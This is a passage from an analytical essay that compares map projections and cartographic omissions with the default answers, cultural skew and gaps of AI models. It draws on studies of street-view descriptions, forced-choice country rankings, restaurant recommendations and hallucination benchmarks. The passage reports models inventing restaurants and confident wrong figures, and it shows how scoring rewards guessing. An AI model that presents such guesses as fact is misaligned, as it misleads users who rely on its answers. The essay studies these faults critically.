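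Journalists also made mistakes. The Associated Press's *U.N. General Assembly endorses a new world map* (2026) says Equal Earth shows locations more accurately, but the projection actually improves relative size. Political Geography Now's *Africa and the World Map* (2026), which corrects the press coverage, points out that Equal Earth makes Africa and other continents look somewhat stretched or squashed. The older Robinson projection is a compromise that exaggerates northern areas much less than Mercator does and keeps shapes fairly familiar.

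Monmonier told the Associated Press that there is no point in using Mercator outside navigation. That seems right for wall maps but too strong for phone maps. Latitude barely changes across a city, so Mercator enlarges every block by almost the same amount, and it preserves the angles of street corners. Web maps use a close relative of Mercator for these reasons, and because north stays in the same direction as users zoom and pan. Crowe (2026), in *The United Nations, Mercator and Equal Earth*, calls web maps Mercator's last main stronghold and sees a problem only when users zoom out too far. Google addressed that problem on desktop computers in 2018 by showing a globe at the widest view. Campaigners who now want Google and Apple to change their maps should ask about the widest view, since an equal-area projection would not help people using a street map in Lagos.

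### What people remember of the map

Togo's foreign minister told the Assembly that maps influence collective perceptions, and Peters had based his case on the same belief. Monmonier found no evidence in Harley's work for this kind of claim, and geographers have since tested it directly.

The largest experiment, reported in *The Influence of Map Projections on People's Global-Scale Cognitive Map* (Lapon, Ooms and De Maeyer, 2020), was a short online game in eight languages. Each player resized ten pairs of countries, regions or continents until their relative sizes looked right. More than 130,000 people took part within three months. After removing incomplete and careless entries, the researchers had 970,820 estimates from 97,082 people.

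If years of looking at Mercator maps had shaped people's ideas of country size, players would have made northern countries too large and equatorial ones too small. Lapon and colleagues tested this with seven pairs in which one country lay near the equator and the other was at least 35 degrees of latitude away, such as Nigeria and Sweden. The estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true proportions, 0.76 with those on a Robinson map and 0.64 with those on a Mercator map. Older players had probably seen more Mercator maps at school, but their estimates were no closer to Mercator proportions than those of younger players.

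True and Mercator proportions are strongly correlated, at 0.89, so the estimates would have agreed somewhat with Mercator even if nobody had learned anything from it. With true size held constant, the correlation with Mercator calculated from the published figures is about −0.3. The minus sign is weak evidence that the estimates leaned away from Mercator, because there were only seven pairs and players tended to make small countries too big and large ones too small. Canada and Russia, which Mercator enlarges because they are so far north, are also very large.

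The results for continents fit the campaign's claim even less well. Players made Africa too large compared with every continent except Europe, and Europe too large compared with every other continent. North America, which Mercator also enlarges, came out about right. Lapon and colleagues suggest that Europe may seem big because the news mentions it often, though they didn't test this.

The players were volunteers, mostly men and mostly with higher education, and they judged outlines that were not shown on a map. There is also some contrary evidence. Among young men with higher education, those from countries where people were most familiar with the Robinson map gave more accurate estimates than those from Mercator countries. But schools that use better maps may also teach more geography, so the projection may not be the cause.

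Smaller studies also did not find a Mercator effect on estimates of area. *Area Estimation of World Regions* (Battersby and Montello, 2009) tested students, and *Another Look at the Mercator Effect on Global-Scale Cognitive Maps* (2022) tested samples at two universities. The 2022 study also asked people to point from their home city towards other cities along the route a jet would fly, and their answers showed clear signs of Mercator or a similar rectangular map. On such a map, Tokyo lies almost due west of New York, but the shortest route starts towards the north-north-west. People had apparently picked up an error about direction from the map, rather than the error about area that critics had complained about for decades.

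This shows that we can't tell how a default affects people just by measuring how inaccurate it is. A Mercator map is still a bad way to compare continents, because it gets their sizes wrong even if readers aren't misled.

### The street that a model sees

When a user asks a model to describe a photograph without saying who is looking at it, the model gives a default description. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, tested whether this default is equally close to the descriptions the model gives from the perspectives of different world regions. They showed GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3,000 street-view photographs, balanced by country and type of scene. Each model described every photograph eight times, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of seven prompts that gave the cultural context of a world region,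 for 72,000 descriptions in total.

To compare the descriptions, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two descriptions is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is zero when the vectors point the same way. Averaged over the photographs and models, the Europe and Northern America version was 0.134 from the neutral one, and the other six regions averaged 0.174. Europe and Northern America was the closest region to neutral in all three models.

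In another task the models scored the same streets from 0 to 100 for safety, liveliness, wealth, beauty, boredom and depression. The Europe and Northern America prompt again moved the scores least, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the model, and the sub-Saharan Africa prompt moved them most, by 0.35 to 0.51. Wealth and safety scores shifted more than beauty scores, which is worrying because a city might use wealth and safety scores to decide where to spend money.

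We should be careful about calling this a Western default. In the descriptions, Oceania was among the regions furthest from neutral, although most of its people live in Australia and New Zealand. Perhaps the models associated the word with Pacific islands. When Zhao and colleagues used finer regions, Australia and New Zealand joined Northern America and Western Europe in the group whose scores moved least. The instructions and descriptions were also all in English, which might explain the default, since someone who writes in English is more likely than average to live in one of those places. Repeating the study in Hindi or Swahili would show whether the neutral answer moves with the language. All three developers have since released newer models, so the exact figures describe products that many people no longer use.

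The comparison with human writers is more troubling. Zhao and colleagues compared models' descriptions of 1,000 photographs from Geograph, an archive in which volunteers photograph and describe Britain and Ireland square by square, with the volunteers' own. Telling a model to adopt a British context reduced the distance between its descriptions and the volunteers', which was more than 0.5, by only 0.005 to 0.016. The volunteers' texts were also more varied. Their average distance from their own centre was 0.73, against about 0.4 for the models. The volunteers were less positive in tone, averaging 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.98.

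The researchers also looked at pairs of streets that people of different ages, genders or countries had ranked differently in an earlier survey. In 82% of cases, the model made the same choice for every group. A planner who relied on the model to map perceived safety might never learn that, for example, women and men disagreed about a street.

Researchers have begun to use the same method to look for defaults in pictures. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) introduces a test of 280 everyday requests that name no place, such as "a living room", and compares the results with those for the same requests set in particular countries. It examines prompt revision, in which a system rewrites the user's request before drawing the picture. If the rewriting adds a culture that the user never mentioned, the developer can change the default without retraining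 the image model.

### Whether an answer can be neutral

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can't fully remove the skew seen in these results from a model's answers to political questions. They define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. In their view, a moderate answer isn't neutral because moderation is also a political position, and silence isn't neutral because it helps whichever side is already stronger. They argue that even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. They also describe practical obstacles, including slanted training data and randomness in each answer, which means that a model that is balanced on average can still be one-sided in a particular case.

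This is a good argument, but it is weaker than Gauss's theorem, which rules out every possible flat map without distortion. Fisher and colleagues rely on a demanding sense of the word "neutral". Their claim about silence, for example, concerns effects, but when a referee applies the rules evenly, the stronger team usually wins, and few people would call that bias. They concede that a narrower neutrality, which concerns the reasons behind a rule and not its results, may be possible for people who accept the values it rests on. The argument also has little bearing on measured facts, because a model doesn't need to balance anything when it gives the height of a mountain.

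Their practical advice is still useful despite these objections. Since neutrality comes in degrees, they set out eight ways to approximate it and list the drawbacks of each. A model can refuse to answer, which is even-handed but unhelpful. It can give a related fact that avoids the question, or set out all the reasonable views, though someone has to decide which views are reasonable. It can take a side and label the answer as biased. Over many conversations, a developer can treat all users alike, match each user's own leanings, or publish the system's known biases. The last option is to have many differently biased systems and let people choose among them. Like a map projection, each method preserves one property at the expense of another.

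Fisher and colleagues also tested models, and their results show that balanced answers can also distort. They asked several models 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, expecting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, set out several viewpoints in 69% of its replies, as though the rights were in dispute. The researchers decided which kind of answer was correct for each category, so another team with different values might have marked the same replies as correct.

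### Publishing the default and its skew

Mercator's distortion is easy to account for once someone knows about it, because the formula gives the exact enlargement at every latitude. The formula can also be reversed, so a program can recover the latitude and longitude of any point on the map and redraw the world in Equal Earth, except for the polar regions that the map had to cut off. Because Mercator's purpose is public, a teacher can see that the map wasn't designed for comparing continents.

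The closest thing a model has to a projection's formula is a measurement such as Zhao and colleagues' average distance from the neutral answer. It works a little like Tissot's circles, but uses test photographs. An average over 3,000 streets doesn't predict the skew for another street, or for a question about marriage or land reform. A user who knows the skew also can't use it to recover what local people would have said, because asking for a British view moved the descriptions only slightly towards those of British writers and left out most of their variety.

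A map projection can also be checked against the globe. Surveyors have measured Greenland, so everyone can agree on how much a map distorts it. Auditors can check a model's measured facts in the same way, and they can check facts set by decision against the decree. There is no agreed original for the tone of a description or the order of its points. Zhao and colleagues state that "Europe and Northern America" describes the position of the model's output, not a correct view of cities, and that human benchmarks also come from a particular history and place. Anyone who publishes a measure of skew therefore has to name the people it was measured against.

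A developer can more easily state the purpose of a default answer, by publishing its guidelines for raters and the instructions it gives the model. But a purpose as broad as "help a general user" rules out almost no answers, unlike a mapmaker's aim of keeping compass bearings straight, which rules out many projections. A deployer with a narrower product can state a more specific purpose.

Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break a system's leanings down by type and list their likely sources, with separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open who should decide what goes on it. Such a label would be worth having, if only because people who choose a model for a school or a newsroom currently have so little information. But Fisher and colleagues also cite research in which models swayed people's political decisions even when those people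 knew about the bias. Unlike a warning about Greenland's true size, which gives readers a figure to correct with, a warning that a model leans to the left gives them no way to work out what an unslanted answer would have been.

Developers could also game a published score. If the label showed only how much further the African and Asian versions lie from the neutral answer, a developer could eliminate the gap by training the model to ignore the regional prompt. The model would then describe every region the same way and look perfectly fair. To catch this, the label would need to report how much of the variety in human answers the model keeps, as Zhao and colleagues did with the Geograph texts.

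Publishing a model's default answer and its skew therefore looks workable for products with a fixed job, but much less workable for a general chatbot, because users can ask it anything and someone has to choose which questions to sample. The United Nations resolution is a sensible guide because it ties the choice of projection to the map's purpose. A city that wants a model to score its streets for safety could first ask a few hundred residents to score the same photographs, then publish the gap between their scores and the model's by neighbourhood, age and gender, and repeat the exercise whenever the developer changes the model. If the gap is large, the city can use the residents' scores instead.

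## What is left out of maps and models

Mapmakers stretch some places through projection and leave others out altogether, and a reader who has never seen a missing church or village has no reason to suspect the omission. Harley, in *Silenzi e segreti*, the Italian translation of his 1988 essay "Silences and Secrecy", calls these omissions silences and argues that historians should study them as closely as what mapmakers drew. Mapmakers left some things out under orders and others out of routine, following rules nobody had thought to question about what belongs on a map.

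Harley wants to explain political omissions, so he deliberately ignores the many that come from ignorance, missing data, mistakes or lack of space. A critic of AI models can't ignore those so easily, since missing data is the most obvious explanation for a poor answer about a small place.

### Withheld on purpose, dropped by routine

In a letter of 13 November 1504, the king of Portugal forbade mapmakers to make globes or to chart the west coast of Africa beyond the Congo. The crown wanted to protect the trade its navigators had opened. An official at the royal hydrographic office collected charts that broke the rule and removed the forbidden coast, and pilots who gave or sold charts to foreigners faced the death penalty. It is unclear whether such measures worked. In 1502 Alberto Cantino, an agent of the Duke of Ferrara, bribed a Portuguese mapmaker to copy what was probably the official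 chart. Harley notes that historians still disagree about how far the Portuguese policy of secrecy went.

Harley finds a silence on Gerardus Mercator's 1554 map of Europe that nobody seems to have ordered. Mercator used four styles of cross to distinguish the seats of the pope, patriarchs, archbishops and bishops. His symbols for secular places vary in size without clear grades, down to a plain dot for the smallest. Harley takes this as support for the power of the Church, but Mercator may have had good lists of bishoprics and no comparable list that ranked the towns of a dozen kingdoms. In his conclusion, Harley admits that it is often hard to tell whether a silence came from censorship, from habit, from both, or from mapmakers who were slow to update their maps.

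AI developers leave things out both deliberately and by routine. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about making a bomb does so deliberately, as does a mapmaker who blurs a military base at a government's request. Omission by routine is probably much more common. For example, an engineer might write a filter that keeps only pages resembling an encyclopaedia. If the residents of a village write about it only in a chat group, the filter removes the village from the training text, even though the engineer never considered it.

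A historian of Portugal can cite the king's letter, but AI developers seldom publish their filters in any detail, so outsiders have to work out what is missing from the models' answers.

### Twenty million forced choices

For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham did this with 20.3 million queries, sent between March and May 2025 to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The title adapts the "male gaze" of feminist film theory. They argue that a model also represents places from a particular position, which depends on its training data, designers and owners.

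Every query followed the form of "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The researchers wrote 311 comparisons. Some were loosely related to published statistics, while others, such as which country has smellier people, had no connection to them. The researchers compared places at four scales: 197 countries, the states of Brazil and the United States, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. With each query, they instructed the model to reply with one place name and nothing else, adding, "You have to pick one."

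The researchers asked about each pair twice, in both orders, because the model sometimes favoured whichever place came first. If one place won both times, it gained a point and the other lost one. A split result counted as a tie. For 197 countries this takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per comparison, and a country's score can run from −196 to 196.

*New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026), a press summary of the authors' research, reports that the model tended to choose richer places, such as the United States and Western Europe, as better, smarter, happier or more innovative. Large parts of Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America were much more likely to rank near the bottom. When asked where people are more beautiful, the model favoured whiter or wealthier neighbourhoods in all three cities. But the rankings didn't always follow income,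 and Brazil and Nigeria both ranked well for music.

Kerche and colleagues describe an earlier study with similar findings. Manvi and co-authors (2024) asked models about the likability, attractiveness and intelligence of people in different places. They expected random answers, since the models had no facts to go on, but the models rated people in richer areas more favourably. Manvi and co-authors also found that models made more factual errors about poorer places.

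Kerche and colleagues explain their rankings by five biases, which they say overlap.

| Bias | How it works | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model favours places with plenty of text that developers can easily collect, most of it in English | France comes first for "artsy" people, while much of Africa and parts of Central Asia come near the bottom |
| Pattern | The model repeats the pairings of words that occur most often | Every high-income country is in the top group for "smarter" people, and Chad is last |
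| Averaging | The model reduces many different sources to one familiar theme | Iran comes first for poetry traditions, probably because of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes too mild for safety training to remove | Costa Rica has the best "vibes" and North Korea the worst |
| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something people can count | The United States and Israel rank high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because of their venture capital |

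This is a helpful list of things to look for, but it explains the results only loosely. The researchers arrived at the five biases by reading their own maps, and they say in a note that they did not compare the rankings with other statistics. Under averaging bias, for example, they say a shortage of varied text put Iran first for poetry, because one famous tradition stood out, and Western Sahara last for musicians. Both explanations may be right, but if a shortage of text can move a country either up or down, we need a way to predict which. A researcher could count how often each country's name appears near words such as "musician" in a public collection of web text, then check whether the counts predict the rankings.

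A mapmaker who knew nothing about music in Western Sahara could leave it blank on a map of musicians. But GPT-4o-mini was instructed to pick one when comparing Western Sahara with each other country, so a lack of text about Western Sahara put it in last place.

### Is the bias correctable?

Kerche and colleagues conclude that bias is an intrinsic feature of generative AI and "not a correctable anomaly". Their audit can't establish this, partly because the forced choice produces losers whatever the model is like. Each point one country gains is lost by another, so the scores in each ranking add up to zero. A completely even-handed model would still put some country at the bottom unless every pair tied, as would happen if it always named the first country it read. The evidence of bias is that the same regions lost so often, and on questions as different as bread and intelligence.

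The instruction also ruled out the most obvious correction, which is to say that a question like "Which country has smarter people?" has no good answer. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in the ordinary way for the best country in the world, it set out several criteria and named several countries. All of them were rich and most were Western, so the longer answer had the same bias, but a user would at least have learned that the choice depends on the criteria. The audit therefore measures which places the model favors when it is forced to choose, not how it answers by default. That is still useful to know, because a company that ranked cities from one-word answers would force the choice in much the same way.

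Even under this instruction, about 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals. In one rejected reply, the model answered "Japan" when asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi. Refusals and ties were most common for insulting questions about ugliness or stupidity, and least common for questions about safety, corruption or political stability. Kerche and colleagues strongly suspect that post-training explains the difference, since human raters would have marked down insults to people but not judgements of whole societies. If they are right, OpenAI had already corrected some of the answers, at least on the surface.

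The choice of model is another limit. To check that GPT-4o-mini was typical, the researchers compared it with the larger GPT-4o on one question, which country is more LGBTQ+ friendly, and found that 3% of the choices differed. People have written a lot about that subject, so the two models might well agree on it and still differ on smells or stinginess. All the prompts were in English, and OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models. The researchers expect particular rankings to change.

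The researchers also did not try to correct anything. They recommend that developers give more weight to sources that communities produce, pay local archives for their material, and publish error and refusal rates by region. They think these measures would reduce the harm but not remove its cause, centuries of unequal record-keeping. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the one in their abstract.

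### What a complete list fixes

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) tested a correction in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*. They asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. They sent nearly a million queries, each describing one of 320 imaginary users who differed in age, income, sex and whether they lived nearby. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named matched no real establishment in the neighbourhood, though some may have closed or been missing from the reference list. The models never mentioned 94.2% of the real restaurants to any user.

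These faults could have two causes. A model might omit a restaurant because it has too little information, which better data should fix, or because of how it chooses, in which case better data won't help much. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighbourhood and told them to choose ten.

The models almost entirely stopped inventing restaurants, but on average a model still never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on the list for any user. Chance can't explain this. If a model picked ten restaurants at random for each query, the probability of leaving out a given restaurant would be 0.9 per query and 0.9³²⁰, or practically zero, over all 320 queries. The models also left out many of the same restaurants. If each had left out 41.5% independently, about 0.415⁵, or 1.2%, of the restaurants would have been left out by all five, but the actual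 share was nearly a fifth.

So better data stopped the model from inventing restaurants, but it still left out real ones. Newer models are slowly improving on both. GPT-4o-mini, the model in Kerche and colleagues' audit, invented 35.2% of the restaurants it named without a list, and the newer GPT-6 Luna invented 24.3%. The share of real restaurants that never appeared fell only from 97.7% to 91.1%. With web search, GPT-6 Luna invented significantly fewer restaurants in only two of the five cities, and it left out more real ones in three.

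Omission isn't always a fault. Anyone who names ten restaurants out of a hundred must leave out ninety, and some of those may serve bad food. The models don't simply favour the powerful, either. When Chen and colleagues simulated many people following the recommendations, spending moved from chains and fast food to independent restaurants with table service, the opposite of what we would expect from Harley's rule, "the more powerful, the more prominent". Omission is harder to justify for restaurants in neighbourhoods with few online reviews, because the models ignored a larger share of them even when they were on the list. The number of reviews in a neighbourhood partly reflects how long its restaurants have been open and whether their customers write reviews.

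The omissions also depended on the user. The models chose from the same list for everyone, but the typical bill at the restaurants they recommended to the richest users was more than twice that at the ones they recommended to the poorest. Some of this gap may reflect useful tailoring to users' budgets. But when the researchers gave every user the same generous budget, the typical bill was still about $13 higher for the richest. Two chatbot users may therefore get different incomplete lists, with nothing to indicate that anything was left out.

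Omission also looks correctable, although not by adding data. A restaurant app could use the model to identify which places on a list suit the user, then use ordinary software to pick ten of them at random. The model might still exclude some restaurants unfairly, but the rest would all be shown some of the time.

### Blanks, elephants and fluent text

Harley begins his essay with a story by the economist E. F. Schumacher, who got lost in Leningrad and couldn't find the enormous churches in front of him on his map. His interpreter explained that Soviet maps didn't show churches. When Schumacher pointed to one that was on the map, the interpreter said it was a museum, and that only the "living churches" were left out. Schumacher noticed the omission because he could see the churches, but the map would have looked complete to someone studying it in London.

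Readers can't always see the gaps in a map. If the mapmaker leaves out a whole category, such as working churches, nothing on the map shows that it is missing. But every location within the map's frame has a place on the paper, so an unexplored interior appears as an empty area, and readers can see that the mapmaker had nothing to put there or chose to put nothing.

Mapmakers often disliked those empty areas. In 1733 Jonathan Swift made fun of geographers who "Place elephants for want of towns" on their maps of Africa. Few readers would take an elephant for the result of a survey, but some early printed maps of North America are more misleading. Harley suggests that European engravers, working from sketches with blank areas, may have filled them with the kind of landscape they knew from home. He also considers other explanations, including that promoters of the colonies wanted the land to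 look inviting. Whatever the reason, the invented scenery was in the same style as the rest of the map, so a buyer couldn't tell which parts somebody had seen.

When a model makes something up, the result is much more like the engraver's landscape than the elephant. A written answer has no frame in which an empty area could appear. The model writes "I don't know" only if training has made those words likely. Otherwise it produces a restaurant name that sounds right for the neighbourhood, in a sentence as fluent as those about real restaurants.

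Models can fill in a map wrongly even when no information is missing. In July 2026 an American official showed a map of Africa at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro on which every country had the wrong label. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara and Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa. The Jerusalem Post's *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference*, a Reuters story, says that the image carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools. The State Department took "full responsibility" and said a staff member had changed the slides in a hurry. Any atlas shows where Nigeria is, so more data about Africa would not have prevented the mistake. An image generator produces a picture that looks like a labelled map, without necessarily checking the labels against the borders. Ordinary mapping software reads each country's name and outline from the same record, so it would have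 put the names in the right places. People in the audience posted screenshots of the errors, but they would have been much less likely to notice an invented clinic in a small town.

### When a model guesses

Facts about small places are a good test of whether a model will leave a question unanswered, because few of them appear in its training text. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The questions came from official statistics, local newspapers and local Reddit forums. On questions about local events and local life, the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, got 56.8% right. On questions that called for a number, such as a county's median household income, the best system got 15.5% right.

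The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers counted a number as correct only if it was within 2% of the true figure, and few residents could state their county's median income that precisely. What the models did when they had no reliable figure is more revealing. GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of the numerical questions and the later GPT-4.1 answered all of them, but both had an accuracy of 6.2%. For every hundred questions, GPT-4.1 therefore gave about 94 wrong numbers and GPT-4o fewer than 40. Gao and colleagues suggest that a change in training data or in post-training could explain the difference. Post-training seems more likely, since new data should have made GPT-4.1 more accurate as well as more willing to answer.

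Web search helped less than one might expect. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on numbers from 6.2% to 15.5%, but lowered its score on the other questions from 47.0% to 35.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on those questions rose from 52.5% to 56.8%. (Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that is the distance from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without search.)

More text about a place doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) asked models more than 12,000 questions from the same kinds of source. On questions based on news stories, models did better on urban areas than on rural ones, as availability bias would predict. On questions based on social media, they did worse on urban areas, where they struggled with slang and complicated conversations. Models were also better at concrete questions about a place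 than at questions about its culture or the relationships between its people. Collecting more posts from a big city might therefore do little to improve a model's answers about it.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing across a much wider range of subjects. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge on more than 40 topics. At launch, all but three of the models were more likely to make something up than to answer correctly. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. The company calls this the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November.

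The rate has surprisingly little to do with how many questions a model answers correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right.

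Developers can also change the rate without adding much knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier model, while accuracy rose only modestly. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the later figure, 59%, doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. Whether a model leaves a blank is therefore a design choice, at least in the sense that developers can measure how often it guesses and train it to guess less.

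Test scores give developers a reason to have models guess rather than leave questions blank. Suppose a model has a probability *q* of answering a question correctly. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess earns *q* points on average, so guessing beats a blank whenever *q* is above zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, as it does in the net score, a guess earns *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, on average, and beats a blank only when *q* is above one half. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, the model should answer only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Someone who uses a chatbot to settle a bet may be happy with *k* = 1. A deployer whose users are looking for a hospital at night might set *k* at 9, and the model should then give an address only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

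Blanks also have drawbacks. A model that declines questions about small towns more often than questions about big cities serves the towns' residents worse, although they at least learn that they need to look elsewhere. This is a good reason to publish refusal rates by region, as Kerche and colleagues suggest.

Measuring how often a model guesses doesn't help with lists. A model can recommend ten real restaurants, without giving a wrong answer or refusing, and leave out hundreds of others. The deployer, which usually has the full list, has to show what is missing. An app could print "10 of 214 restaurants within a mile" above the model's suggestions and link to the other 204, omitting only places that have asked not to appear, as some communities ask of mapmakers.

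## Who orders a name or an answer changed

Mapmakers and developers make most of their choices themselves, often without noticing. Occasionally a government orders a particular change, which is the most direct form of what Harley called external power. Because such orders are dated and signed, we can trace one from the president who signed it to the maps on people's phones, and see who had to obey it and who chose to.

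### An order about part of a gulf

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order renaming the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Names That Honor American Greatness* (2025), he justified the change on the grounds that the Gulf supplied about 14% of the country's crude oil, supported large fisheries and had long been "an indelible part of America".

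Under a 1947 law, the United States Board on Geographic Names and the Interior Secretary jointly set names for federal use. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Actions* (2026) says the board considers most proposals case by case. It usually changes a name in the United States either to match established local usage or to remove a problem, such as an offensive or duplicate name. For a feature that crosses the Mexican border, its procedures call for coordination with Mexico's naming authority. These procedures generally don't apply when a president sets a name by executive order, and the board then only has to record the new name. Trump gave agency heads seven days to review their appointees to the board.

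The board keeps domestic names in a database called the Geographic Names Information System (GNIS). On 7 February the Interior Secretary ordered the board to change the entry, and it did so within days. Trump had directed the Secretary to rename the American continental shelf, as far as the sea boundary with Mexico and Cuba, but the database had one entry for the whole gulf, so the new name covered all of it. The BBC's *Google Maps updates Gulf of Mexico name for US users* quotes a GNIS listing that describes the Gulf of America as a body of water with "southwestern and southern shores in Mexico".

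Trump wanted all references to the Gulf of Mexico removed from GNIS, but the entry began by describing the Gulf of America as "formerly known as the Gulf of Mexico". Dropping the old name completely would have made the register much less useful to anyone searching for that name.

The order binds federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service explains that private companies and other countries don't have to adopt the board's names. When countries that share a feature can't agree on its name, a United Nations group of experts on names recommends that everyone accept the name each country uses.

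### Companies that followed

Google changed its maps on 10 February. Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* (2025) said that people in the United States would see "Gulf of America", people in Mexico would see "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else would see "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)". On a phone, Google works out the user's country from the SIM card, the network and the language and region settings. On the web, it uses the region chosen in the search settings or, if none is chosen, the device's location.

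Google presented this as a long-standing practice, and it does treat other waters similarly. NPR's *Who will call it the Gulf of America?* notes that Google shows Japanese users the Sea of Japan, South Korean users the East Sea, and most other users both names. A fixed rule spares Google from judging each name on its merits, but Google still had to decide that a national register should determine the name shown to everyone in that country, even when most people there use another.

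Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, wrote to Google that under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country's sovereignty extends only 12 nautical miles from its coast. This is a weak argument about names, because the convention covers rights over waters, not what they are called, and the United States has never ratified it. Mexico's objection to the new label over its own waters was stronger, since Trump's instruction to the Secretary covered only the American shelf. Fortune (2025) reports that Google refused in a letter to change its policy, and that Sheinbaum announced in May that Mexico had sued the company.

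Apple adopted the new name in the United States within about a day of Google but published no policy. Pixel Envy's *The Digital Mapmakers Are Falling in Line* quotes a Bloomberg report that Apple planned to extend the change to users worldwide. At that point Bing, MapQuest and Mapbox had not changed their maps. John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, asked Apple what users abroad should expect to see and got no answer, so he asked his followers in other countries for screenshots (*Golfo del Gringo Loco*, 2025). He observed that a company that hasn't declared a policy can change its labels without having to withdraw anything.

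The same chain worked much faster the second time. On 27 August 2026, Trump ordered that Lake Ontario be renamed Lake America. The order's title refers to honouring the American history of the Great Lakes. Axios' *Trump moves to rename Lake Ontario to "Lake America"* (2026) links the order to the collapse of trade talks with Canada, and reports that about 47% of the lake is in the United States. The board has had an agreement with Canada since 1989 to coordinate names along the border, but the order bypassed that too. Google had taken three weeks to change the Gulf's name, largely because it waited for GNIS, but it changed the lake's within three days.

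Apple had made the same change by 2 September. According to OPB's *Apple changes Lake Ontario name to 'Lake America' for US users* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said Trump had contacted the company "directly". We can't tell whether the contact made a difference, since Apple had also adopted the Gulf's new name quickly.

The American order had no force in Canada, but it led to the new name appearing by accident on some Canadian government websites too, as Crellin (2026) reports in *Google Maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' in US*. In The Korea Times' *Google Maps now shows 'Lake America' in US, not 'Lake Ontario'* (2026), an Ontario minister explains that some provincial sites pull their maps directly from Google and that officials were reviewing them. Google explained in Axios' *Google Maps switches to "Lake America"* (2026) that web developers who embed a map can choose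 its region, and that "Lake Ontario" appears when the region is Canada. Some officials had presumably never had a reason to check that setting.

### Organisations that kept the old name

Within three days of Trump's Gulf order, the Associated Press decided to keep "Gulf of Mexico" while acknowledging the new name. It accepted his renaming of the Alaskan mountain Denali as Mount McKinley. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Proper Names* summarises the agency's reasons: the mountain lies entirely within the United States, whereas the Gulf has a much older name and borders Mexico. This is a sensible way to treat a fact set by decision, because it depends on how far the decision-maker's authority extends.

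The agency's choice matters beyond its own stories because many other writers follow its stylebook. Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, cites a figure of 45.5 million users a month in 100 countries. Poynter also reported that the White House barred the agency from two events in February. The White House later barred it from the Oval Office and Air Force One. A federal judge ordered the White House to lift those restrictions, and The Map Room's *A Patient Gulf of Mexico Explainer* notes that the White House appealed. Trump's order did not apply to news organisations, but the agency lost access for declining to follow it. The New York Times and Reuters also kept the old name. A Times spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the paper reflects "settled, common usage".

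OpenStreetMap, the world map that volunteers edit, has separate fields for different kinds of name, so its editors can avoid choosing a single one. Dave@lemmy.nz, a forum user, looked up the record during the dispute and found "Gulf of America" entered as the official name in the United States and the Gulf of Mexico still entered as the ordinary English name. A note warned editors that volunteers would reverse any change made without discussion. But somebody still has to decide which field the public map displays, and Pixel Envy describes that choice as contentious.

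Companies with business in the Gulf had no rule to follow. Bloomberg Law's *America or Mexico?* (2025) found that, of roughly 20 large companies that had mentioned the Gulf to investors in recent years, fewer than half had adopted the new name by May. ConocoPhillips kept the old one, Exxon Mobil wrote "the Gulf", and Southwest Airlines stopped mentioning it. Chevron's chief executive said, "If Google Maps is using it—then Chevron is using it". Chevron had used the name in an earnings release on 31 January, ten days before Google's maps changed, although Google had already announced its intention. Google had justified its own choice by pointing to GNIS, so both companies could cite someone else's decision.

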